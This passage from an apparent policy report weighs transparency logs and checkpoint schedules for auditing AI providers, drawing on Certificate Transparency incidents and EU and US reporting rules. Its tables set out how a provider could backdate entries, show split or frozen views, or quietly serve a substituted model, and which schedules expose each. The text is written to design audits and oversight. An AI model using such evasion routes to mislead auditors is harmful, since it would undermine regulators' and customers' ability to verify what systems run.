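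| The provider cannot find the file | The expert learns nothing about the model, and the court decides whether to hold the loss against the provider |

The expert also needs the original request, the system prompt with its salt, and the settings that control randomness. If the agency kept a signed answer naming the weights digest, the provider cannot claim that a different logged release was in use that day. The published checkpoints also show that the March entry was not fabricated later.

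If the digests match, the court can be confident that the expert is testing the model the provider committed to at the time. The expert still has to determine whether that model was fair or safe. The comparison is possible only if the provider still has the weights, which can fill a terabyte for a large model, so a rule that requires logging also has to say how long providers must keep them.

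## What outside auditors can detect under each publication schedule

The table covers ten ways in which a provider or its log can go wrong under each of five schedules. It assumes that a witness countersigns each checkpoint within a minute, and that the auditor's software checks for new checkpoints every hour and keeps every entry it downloads. The auditor cannot see the provider's servers. "Before each use" means that the provider publishes a checkpoint only just before it puts a new release into service. Under that schedule, customers' software refuses any release without an inclusion proof. The delays are rounded worst cases, measured from the failure to the auditor's alert. A person may need another day to respond.

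| Failure | Before each use | Every minute | Hourly | Daily | Quarterly | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a published entry | Certain, 1 h after the next release | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 2 h | Certain in 25 h | Certain in 92 days | An older checkpoint and a consistency proof |
| Rewriting the unpublished tail | Impossible, but no customer has used the entries yet | Impossible, for a minute's entries | Impossible, for an hour's | Impossible, for a day's | Impossible, for three months' | Customers' signed receipts, which make detection certain for the entries they cover |
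| Backdating an entry | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 1 h if by more than a minute | Certain in 2 h if by more than an hour | Certain in 25 h if by more than a day | Certain in 92 days if by more than a quarter | The entry's stated time and the witnesses' timestamps |
| Omitting an entry | Certain at once, because the client finds no proof | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 2 h | Certain in 25 h | Certain in 92 days | A signed receipt; without one, impossible on the last four schedules |
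| Six-hour change, then reversed | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 2 h | 25% at best | 0.3% at best | Truthful snapshots at times the provider does not choose |
| Split view | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 2 h | Certain in 25 h | Certain in 92 days | The target's checkpoint, to compare with other people's |
| Frozen view | Impossible | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 2 h | Certain in 25 h | Certain in 92 days | Witnesses' timestamps and a fixed timetable |
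| Withheld entry contents | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 1 h | Certain in 2 h | Certain in 25 h | Certain in 92 days | An attempt to download every new entry |
| False entry | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Attestation, or tests of the running system |
| Unlogged parallel system | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | The same, on the parallel system itself |

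"Certain" means that the auditor will notice something wrong, not that the auditor can prove it to anyone else or show that the provider did it on purpose.

### Failures that depend on the schedule

The longer the interval between checkpoints, the further a provider can backdate a log entry without being detected. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions at 14:20, and the provider tightens its safety filter at 14:50 but dates the log entry 14:05 to look as if it had acted before the incident. If checkpoints are published at 14:00 and 15:00, auditors can't detect this, because the real and false times both fall between them. They could detect a false time of 13:30, because the entry would be missing from the 14:00 checkpoint. With a checkpoint every minute, the provider could backdate the change by at most a minute, but with quarterly checkpoints it could do so by weeks.

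Monitors of certificate logs already make this comparison to find late entries. *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (Ayer, 2025) describes an entry dated 05:02 UTC on 13 July in a log run by the certificate authority TrustAsia. A checkpoint signed at 00:58 on 15 July did not yet cover the entry, so the log took at least 43 hours 55 minutes to include it, exceeding the 24-hour limit. The figures would look the same if the log had added the entry promptly but backdated it. TrustAsia said its database had fallen behind, and nobody seems to have doubted this.

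Publishing more often does not let auditors detect changes to entries added since the last publication, but it leaves the operator fewer such entries to change. This may be enough for a log of model releases, since a provider rarely releases two models within a minute.

The publication schedule matters most for snapshots. Hourly snapshots catch any unbroken six-hour change, but one snapshot a quarter has only a 1 in 368 chance of catching such a change, even if the provider doesn't know the snapshot date.

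A frozen view is hardest to detect under the "before each use" schedule. If the provider publishes only when it has something to release, an auditor who sees no new checkpoint for a month cannot tell whether nothing has happened or someone is withholding new checkpoints. If the provider also re-signs the old root at fixed times, as certificate logs do, the auditor can tell the two cases apart.

In most other rows, the quarterly schedule delays detection without preventing it. But 92 days is long enough for customers to delete their saved answers and for the provider to overwrite its server records, so the auditor may learn of a problem after the evidence needed to investigate it is gone.

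### Failures that no schedule exposes

The last two rows are the same in every column because the log contains no evidence of these failures. *AIREP* notes that a producer with a valid key can sign a false report. Publishing every minute would make such a report more current but no more accurate. To catch these failures, an auditor needs a different kind of access.

| Access | What it exposes | What it misses |
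|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints only | Altered entries, split views, frozen views | Everything that depends on reading entries |
| Checkpoints and all entries | Also backdating, withheld contents, brief changes that the provider logged, and omissions for which someone holds a receipt | Whether the entries are true |
| Attestation as well | Also false entries about software, and unlogged systems, on the servers the auditor reaches | Servers the auditor never reaches |
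| Queries to the model, without a log | Probable signs of a substituted model | What changed, and usually any proof |

Each attestation report covers only one server, so a provider that recognises the auditor can send the auditor's requests to honest machines and everyone else's to the parallel system. Before Chrome accepts a certificate log, Google tests whether it is consistent "from every point of view". An auditor of an AI service also needs to test from many points of view, for instance by using accounts in ordinary customers' names and sending requests from several countries.

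### A six-hour substitution

Suppose a provider's log lists model A but not model B, which is cheaper. From 10:00 to 16:00 on a Tuesday, the provider sends the requests of forty business customers, including a law firm, to model B, and then switches back to model A.

With log-before-use, the result depends on whether the firm's software also demands attestation. If it does, the software finds at 10:00 that the server has loaded weights with no log entry, so it sends nothing. The firm then has a report signed by the processor, and anyone can check that the digest in it is missing from the log. The firm also needs the provider's signature on the server's encryption key, because otherwise the provider could say that the server belonged to an impostor. Without attestation, the provider can send model A's genuine inclusion proof and answer with model B, and the software can't detect the substitution.

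For the other four schedules, suppose the log records snapshots of the running system and checkpoints come every minute, at half past each hour, at midnight, or at the end of the quarter. The provider's tools might also log model B automatically at 10:00, and a manager may then want the entry gone by 16:00.

| Schedule | Snapshots during the six hours | When an automatic entry for B becomes public | Latest alert from the auditor | Can the manager delete the entry at 16:00? |
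|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 360 | 10:01 | 11:02 | No |
| Hourly | 6 | 10:30 | 11:31 | No |
| Daily | 0 | Midnight | 01:01 on Wednesday | Yes |
| Quarterly | 0 | End of the quarter | About an hour later | Yes |

If the provider wants to hide model B, it can bypass the automatic tools and enter model A in every snapshot, and no schedule will reveal the substitution. But the provider has to sign 360 false statements on the one-minute schedule and six on the hourly schedule. It signs none on the daily and quarterly schedules, because its servers really are running model A at midnight and at the end of the quarter. If evidence surfaces later, such as a former employee's copy of the routing settings or server records obtained by a court, it would prove that a provider with an hourly log lied at 10:30, 11:30 and so on, but with a daily log it would prove only that the provider made a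 substitution it hadn't recorded.

If the automatic entry does exist, the manager can delete it without leaving a trace on the daily and quarterly schedules, unless the server gave the law firm a signed receipt with its first answer. With a receipt, the firm can prove the deletion shortly after midnight on the daily schedule. On the quarterly schedule it may have to wait three months, because until then the provider can say that the entry is still waiting to be published.

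The firm's staff might notice by lunchtime that the drafts have got worse. If model A's weights are public, the firm can test the answers it received against them, as *API-TAIL* does, and would probably catch a model from another developer. If it saved its prompts and answers, it can still run this test on Wednesday. If model A is closed, the firm can only look for a shift in the answers, and the test for closed models described earlier counts a shift only once it has lasted four days. Either way, the firm would have trouble convincing anyone else. It cannot prove that the answers came from the provider unless the provider signs them, and new hardware could also explain six hours of unusual answers.

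### Proof for others and mere suspicion

Only some failures leave evidence that anyone can check without trusting the auditor who found it, so an auditor may be convinced that a failure occurred but unable to prove it to others.

| Evidence | What a third party can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots | The operator's key signed two conflicting logs | Error or intent, and what the hidden log contained |
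| Two signed checkpoints of different sizes, and all the entries behind the larger one | The same | The same |
| A signed receipt, and all the entries behind a checkpoint signed after the deadline | The operator's key promised an entry that the log lacks | Program error, bad faith or a stolen key |
| An entry dated earlier than a checkpoint that lacks it | The entry is late or backdated | Which of the two |
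| A missing entry without a receipt | Nothing | Whether there was ever anything to log |
| A request for a proof or an entry that went unanswered | Nothing | Whether the server was down |
| An old checkpoint served as the newest | Only that the operator once signed it | Who served it, when and why |
| A shift in the model's answers | A probability, if the third party trusts the answers | What caused the shift |

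The second row relies on a monitor recomputing an old root from its stored entries. *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) gives an example. (An STH, or signed tree head, is a checkpoint in a certificate log.) TrustAsia's log had signed one checkpoint for 228,935 entries and another for 455,962, and could not show that the second extended the first. Ayer's monitor had kept the entries, so it could compute the root of the first 228,935, which differed from the signed root. The larger root commits to every entry under it, so anyone with the same entries can repeat the calculation.

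Receipts also help auditors detect omissions. In 2017 the Chinese certificate authority WoSign's log issued receipts for certificates that it never added, and without those receipts outsiders would have had no evidence of the omission. In *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017), the operator considers two possible causes, a stolen signing key or a program error, and concludes after checking its servers that it was a program error.

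A receipt is less trustworthy once someone else may hold the signing key. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) reported that at 7 pm the evening before, an intruder had reached the key of a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and called all later receipts suspect. But a thief can backdate receipts, so those with earlier dates also deserve some doubt, unless the entry already appears in a checkpoint from before the theft. A provider can leave less of its history open to this doubt by countersigning its checkpoints more often.

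Old checkpoints are the hardest evidence to interpret. McGee (2024), in *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024*, found that a certificate log sometimes returned a much older timestamp and a smaller tree, and suspected that servers or caches were out of sync. A deliberately frozen view would look much the same from outside. *AIREP* sensibly separates "missing" and "indeterminate" from "failure" when comparing records, and an auditor of an AI provider could report its findings in the same categories.

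### How Chrome watches certificate logs

Chrome's team runs the most developed auditing programme, and parts of it would carry over to AI providers. According to Acer, the team's compliance monitor checks logs for availability, inclusion of certificates and consistency, partly in near real time. Logs must be available 99% of the time. The engineer on duty aims to respond within 24 hours and first considers whether the monitor is at fault. The engineer may then contact the log's operator and raise the problem on a public mailing list. The team reviews all open incidents every week.

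Google requires certificate logs to accept its test certificates and checks that they appear on time. In *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*, DeBlasio (2025) reported several hundred late certificates in one log, some from these tests and some from real websites. An auditor could test an AI provider's usage log in the same way, by sending requests and checking for their entries. This wouldn't work for a log of releases, because only the provider can make a release.

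Chrome also audits a sample of the receipts that consenting users' browsers encounter. According to Google's design document, *Opt-in SCT Auditing*, an attacker could still misuse a false certificate unnoticed in various ways.

Google revised its policy for Chrome's CT logs on 3 October 2025. According to *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025), the new text gives some insight into how the Chrome team judges the severity of an incident and is likely to respond, and clarifies how operators should detect and handle incidents. It took effect immediately but applies only to later incidents. Google expects operators to watch for conditions that could lead to a violation and to keep the public mailing list informed.

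Chrome's documentation on the status of logs explains that because Chrome cannot distinguish intentional faults from accidental ones, Google treats serious or sustained violations as having the highest possible severity and retires the log. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) applied the same reasoning to the stolen key. The rule is harsh on honest operators, but without it attackers could avoid retirement by claiming an accident.

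### How quickly people found past failures

| Log | What went wrong | How soon an outsider reported it | Evidence | Chrome's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venafi, February 2017 | A restored backup produced a false root | About 100 minutes | Two conflicting checkpoints | Proposed removal after 6 days |
| TrustAsia 2021, November 2020 | Test servers were connected to the live system | 2 hours 48 minutes | Two conflicting checkpoints | Announced retirement after 13 days |
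| DigiCert Yeti 2022, June 2021 | One bit flipped in one hash | The morning after the first alert | Entries that did not produce the signed root | Retired after 21 days |
| Three DigiCert logs, March 2025 | Overloaded databases left entries out | 14 days after the first slowdown | Receipts for missing entries | Announced the first retirements 14 days after giving notice |

The Venafi log failed after an outage at Amazon's storage service stopped its backups. Venafi, a company that manages certificates, later restored an outdated copy, and the log signed a checkpoint that did not match its earlier history. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) published the conflicting checkpoints. Venafi had noticed within two minutes and stopped the server, but nine monitors had already fetched the false checkpoint. A single monitor that checked once an hour would have had a one in thirty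 chance of catching it. When a false checkpoint is online only briefly, the number of monitors and how often they check therefore matter as much as the publication schedule.

Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued that if the repaired log contained every certificate behind the false root, Venafi had met the intent of the system and should keep its log. Ayer disagreed because the false checkpoint would circulate permanently, and every monitor that came across it would raise an alarm unless somebody built a way to revoke checkpoints. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team pointed to the unpublished tail. Venafi could have issued a receipt promising to include a certificate between the two checkpoints and then dropped the certificate, and outsiders would know only if the receipt surfaced. Venafi replied that it had issued no receipts in those nine minutes, which outsiders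 could not check. The log is one of the 16, out of 23, that Ayer counts as fatal failures.

Test systems caused the other three cases of conflicting roots. *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) announced the removal of a log run by the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe, which had used the same key for a test log and the real one. TrustAsia damaged two logs by cloning its live system for stress tests and then connecting a test machine to the original. The false checkpoint and a correct one carry timestamps a third of a second apart. Ayer recommends log software that detects a reused key or a second writer, and estimates that this and two other changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. An AI provider that tests on a copy of its log should at least give the copy its own key.

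The Yeti 2022 log's failure was harder to detect. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) reports that the monitor Cert Spotter hashed the first 65,569,149 entries and got a different root from the signed one. A single bit was wrong in the hash of one entry, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The log had computed its signed root from the damaged hash, so an auditor who only compared checkpoints might well have missed the error. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) found no evidence that DigiCert was to blame but retired the log anyway, because repairing it would have required finding an input that produced the damaged hash.

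Missing entries took longer to deal with. DigiCert's own review, Blevins (2025), *DigiCert working to address log issues*, dates the first slowdown to 3 March and the first notice, an email from Google, to 17 March. Staff looked into it the next day and found no major problem. One log set off latency alerts from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until the end of the month. The company blames alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership. TrustAsia's monitoring also failed in July 2025, when the figures it used to measure merge delays stopped updating under heavy load. TrustAsia stopped accepting certificates 15 minutes after Ayer's email arrived.

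According to DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, Chrome's auditing of receipts showed that certificates were still missing from the two logs after their error rates had returned to normal. Anyone who checked only whether the servers were responding would have missed this.

Chrome can take two or three weeks to retire a log because certificates do not depend on any single one. Browsers require receipts from several logs, so one failed log cannot stop a certificate from working, according to the agwa.name article. If an AI provider has only one log and an auditor proves it broken, customers whose software requires that log have to switch the check off or stop using the service.

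## Legal reporting schedules and who should run the log

The European Union, California and New York already set deadlines for AI providers to hand over reports, but none of them sets an interval for publishing a log. That interval determines when a provider can no longer alter its records.

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act lists what to record, including the start and end of each use. For other high-risk systems, it does not specify the contents. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that Article 12 calls for "traceability" but that the Act never defines the word.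 Article 12 does not require providers to protect the records from later changes or to give outsiders a digest of them.

According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Article 19 requires the provider to keep the records it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Nobody outside the provider receives them automatically, but an authority can get access by making a reasoned request.

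The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed both duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some providers will have a reason to call a change insignificant. If a provider started its release log before the deadline, an authority could at least see when the system changed.

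General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the code, providers of the riskiest models write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires both public and confidential reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

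| Duty | Interval | Recipient | What outsiders hold in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, usage records | Continuous recording, kept for at least six months | An authority that asks | Nothing |
| EU code, safety framework | Within five business days of each new version; assessment at least every 12 months | AI Office | The AI Office's copy |
| EU code, model report | Before release, with later updates | AI Office | The AI Office's copy |
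| EU code, serious incidents | First report in 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Authorities | Nothing |
| SB 53, transparency report | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | The published text |
| SB 53, risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | The office's copy |
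| SB 53, critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or an emergency authority | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State | Nothing |

Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the code's incident deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains their range, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

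Filing a report with a regulator commits the provider to what it wrote, because the provider cannot change the regulator's copy. But the report covers only what the provider chose to include, and reports tied to releases leave gaps. In 2025 comments on a draft report for California's policymakers, the advocacy group CDT pointed out that developers increasingly release frequent small updates. Each may be too minor to need a report, but together they can change a model considerably. CDT suggested also updating the reports at regular intervals.

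### How well companies keep unverified promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made since 2023, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

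The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of broken promises. A company that scored zero may have done the work without publishing evidence, and for most of the commitments it had not promised to publish any. CDT gives a more direct example of a broken promise, citing a news report that Google broke its 2023 commitment to publish a report for every significant new public model. A release log with a field for the evaluation report would have shown the gap on the day of release.

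Legal duties can be just as hard to check. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the AI Act has a similar rule. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who can only query the model can hardly verify such a summary, because a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it. Queries also cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from data workers or vendors who know a disclosure is false. A logged commitment to the training data would help them, because the developer could not revise its claim after the complaint.

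### What a tamper-evidence rule would add

Suppose an AI system rejects a job applicant in March 2028 and an authority requests the records in August. The provider must still have them, but the authority could not tell if a manager had edited them in July. If the provider had published a countersigned checkpoint every day, the edited records would not match the root published in March.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it undetected. An AI agent's own account gets 0, logs that the provider controls get 1, logs with externally witnessed roots get 2, and records produced inside attested hardware get 3. A provider can comply with Article 12 using grade 1 records. Requiring a countersigned checkpoint once a day would raise them to grade 2. Daily checkpoints are frequent enough here because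 authorities usually ask for records weeks or months later, when only the newest day's entries can still be rewritten undetected.

The rule would also help with old cases. Providers may delete records after six months, but the AI Office has five years to pursue an infringement by the companies it supervises. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests keeping the Merkle roots and inclusion proofs when deleting old records. Five years of daily roots take less than 60 kilobytes. A customer who had saved a signed answer and its proof could then show that the answer was in the log, even if the provider had deleted its own copy.

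Data-protection law limits how much personal data a provider can keep. *Mandato* (2026), a system that records AI agents' actions, logs commitments to sensitive values instead of the values themselves. It also proposes having an accredited service seal and timestamp the checkpoints, which would give them a legal presumption of integrity under the EU's rules on electronic signatures. Anyone who disputed a checkpoint in court would have to show that someone had altered it. The presumption would not cover whether the entries are true.

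The checkpoint rule would also need a rule on contents. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the tool's limit of about 8 megabytes. A digest of a truncated reading is correct, and a witness can countersign it, but it covers only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. The AI Act leaves a similar gap. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the Act points towards attestation of the model version without defining it.

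A log would also help enforce incident deadlines, which usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that has missed a 15-day limit may be tempted to say that it learned of the problem later than it did. If its monitoring tools automatically log a commitment to each internal alert, the checkpoints show that the company had the information by a certain date. The code says companies should start recording before a serious incident, because relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice one.

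### National model registries

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that each government keep a database of the most capable models. Developers would register a model before deployment and confirm or update its entry twice a year. They would report details including its size, computing power, training data, security measures and evaluation results. Most of this would stay confidential, but anyone could check whether a model was registered. Businesses would have to use only registered models, and developers that failed to register would face fines based on turnover.

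A registry like this gives a government legal power that a log lacks, because it identifies a responsible company and lets the government keep an unregistered model off the market. But the fields that McKernon and colleagues summarise don't include a digest of the weights, so a business could check the model's name without knowing whether the provider was serving the registered version. The reviews are also half-yearly, and at the rate of DeepSeek's ten releases in nineteen months, about three releases would come out between one review and the next.

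If the registry were itself a transparency log, each registration and each new release would add an entry with the weights digest. Businesses' software could then refuse any model without an inclusion proof, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The confidential fields could be salted commitments that only officials can open. If witnesses outside the government countersigned the checkpoints, an official could not quietly backdate a favoured company's registration.

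### Choosing the operator

| Operator | Conflict of interest | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | It gains from hiding its own faults | Outside witnesses, and signed receipts for customers |
| A contractor the provider pays | It wants to keep the client | A contract that the provider cannot end without the regulator's consent |
| A regulator | It may want to hide its own mistakes, or a change that another part of government requested | Witnesses outside the government, some of them abroad |
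| Several independent witnesses | They may depend on whoever funds them | Funding from several sources, and a limit on witnesses per owner |

The last row is different in kind, since somebody else still has to run the log and monitor its entries.

McKernon and colleagues prefer government-run registries. They cite the credit-rating agencies whose ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. Running the registry would also build technical expertise in government. The concern about dishonest operators is weaker for a log, because proofs can expose them. A government log would make every release depend on the government's servers. If customers refused unlogged models, an outage on a public holiday could delay an urgent safety fix.

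The choice of auditor matters more. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an auditor who discovers that a provider has rewritten its log has a 60% chance of reporting it if the auditor works for the provider, 90% if the provider pays an outside firm, and 100% if a third party appoints and pays the auditor. These figures are assumed, not measured, but their order is plausible. If nobody outside the provider has witnessed the log, none of the three auditors can discover a rewrite, so the chance of a report is zero.

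The most practical arrangement is probably for the provider or a contractor to run the log, for witnesses with different owners to countersign it, and for a regulator to appoint the auditors and pay them from a levy on providers. The AI Office can already appoint independent experts and auditors for the companies it supervises. Meta's use of Cloudflare shows that outside operators are available, but not who would audit them.

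### What must follow detection

A log deters misconduct only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

```
p × F ≥ G,   so   F ≥ G / p

G = gain from the misconduct      F = penalty
p = chance that someone detects the misconduct and imposes the penalty
```

Suppose a provider saves €1 million by running a cheaper model for six hours. Truthful snapshots taken at random times, averaging one a day, have a 22% chance of recording the change, so the penalty must be at least €4.5 million to deter it. If the regulator acts on only half of the cases it could prove, the penalty must be about €9 million, the same as if the snapshots had caught half as many cases.

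Frequent publication also helps little if the regulator responds slowly. If the regulator takes 15 days, the time California usually allows for an incident report, publishing every minute instead of every day shortens the concealment window by only 6%. A regulator that wants to shorten the window should first set itself a deadline for answering alerts.

Silence is harder to deal with than proven misconduct, because an unanswered request doesn't prove that a company did anything wrong. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give access to their systems and to retain data, and it can fine them for false or incomplete answers. It can also charge them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they refuse an inspection or ignore a formal request for information. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion would owe up to €5 million a day.

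The AI Office can also make a company's own promises binding. A provider that had altered its records could offer to keep a witnessed log from then on, and breaking that promise would bring further fines. The AI Office must publish such decisions with the company's name, so customers would hear of them.

Regulators also need a way to retire a broken log without shutting down the service that depends on it. Providers could enter each release in two logs run by different operators, and customers' software could require proofs from both. If one log failed, the regulator could remove it from the requirement while the provider found a replacement.

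### Providers' objections

Providers will object first that a log reveals trade secrets. Salted commitments hide the contents of entries, and Bindschaedler and colleagues go further by encrypting each record so that the provider can later disclose single events. The AI Office must also protect business secrets when it gives others access to a case file. Entry dates stay visible, but the provider can combine a day's changes into one entry, though recent changes then stay unpublished for longer.

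Security embargoes are a stronger objection, since publishing a fix too soon can help attackers. The provider can log the digest immediately and release the contents later, as Apple and Meta do. Each entry should state when the embargo ends, so that a monitor can flag overdue releases. An unexpected entry may still alert attackers to a fix. Weekly releases reduce this risk, because an urgent fix can go out with the routine changes.

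A log's computing costs are small, as an earlier section showed, but providers need staff to connect every deployment tool to it and answer alarms. EU lawmakers took such burdens into account when they postponed the high-risk duties, noting that technical standards were late and compliance was harder than expected. Small providers could share an operator and publish daily, and the EU code already allows small companies lighter reporting.

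Some providers will also fear that a log entry could be used against them in court. Under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a logging law could treat log entries the same way. CDT warns that transparency mandates in the United States may have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A duty to publish digests might be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about risk, but no court has settled this.

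False alarms would waste regulators' time as well as providers'. A regulator watching 20 providers on a one-minute schedule would receive 28,800 checkpoints a day. If one in a thousand were late for an innocent reason, it would get about 29 alarms a day and might start ignoring them. Waiting for ten minutes of silence before raising an alarm, as suggested earlier for monitors, would remove most of these. If each new entry included a field for its reason, staff could quickly dismiss changed-digest alarms caused by routine recompression, though they should still check a sample. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors publish their false-alarm rate beside their detection rate, because an auditor can catch every fault by flagging everything.
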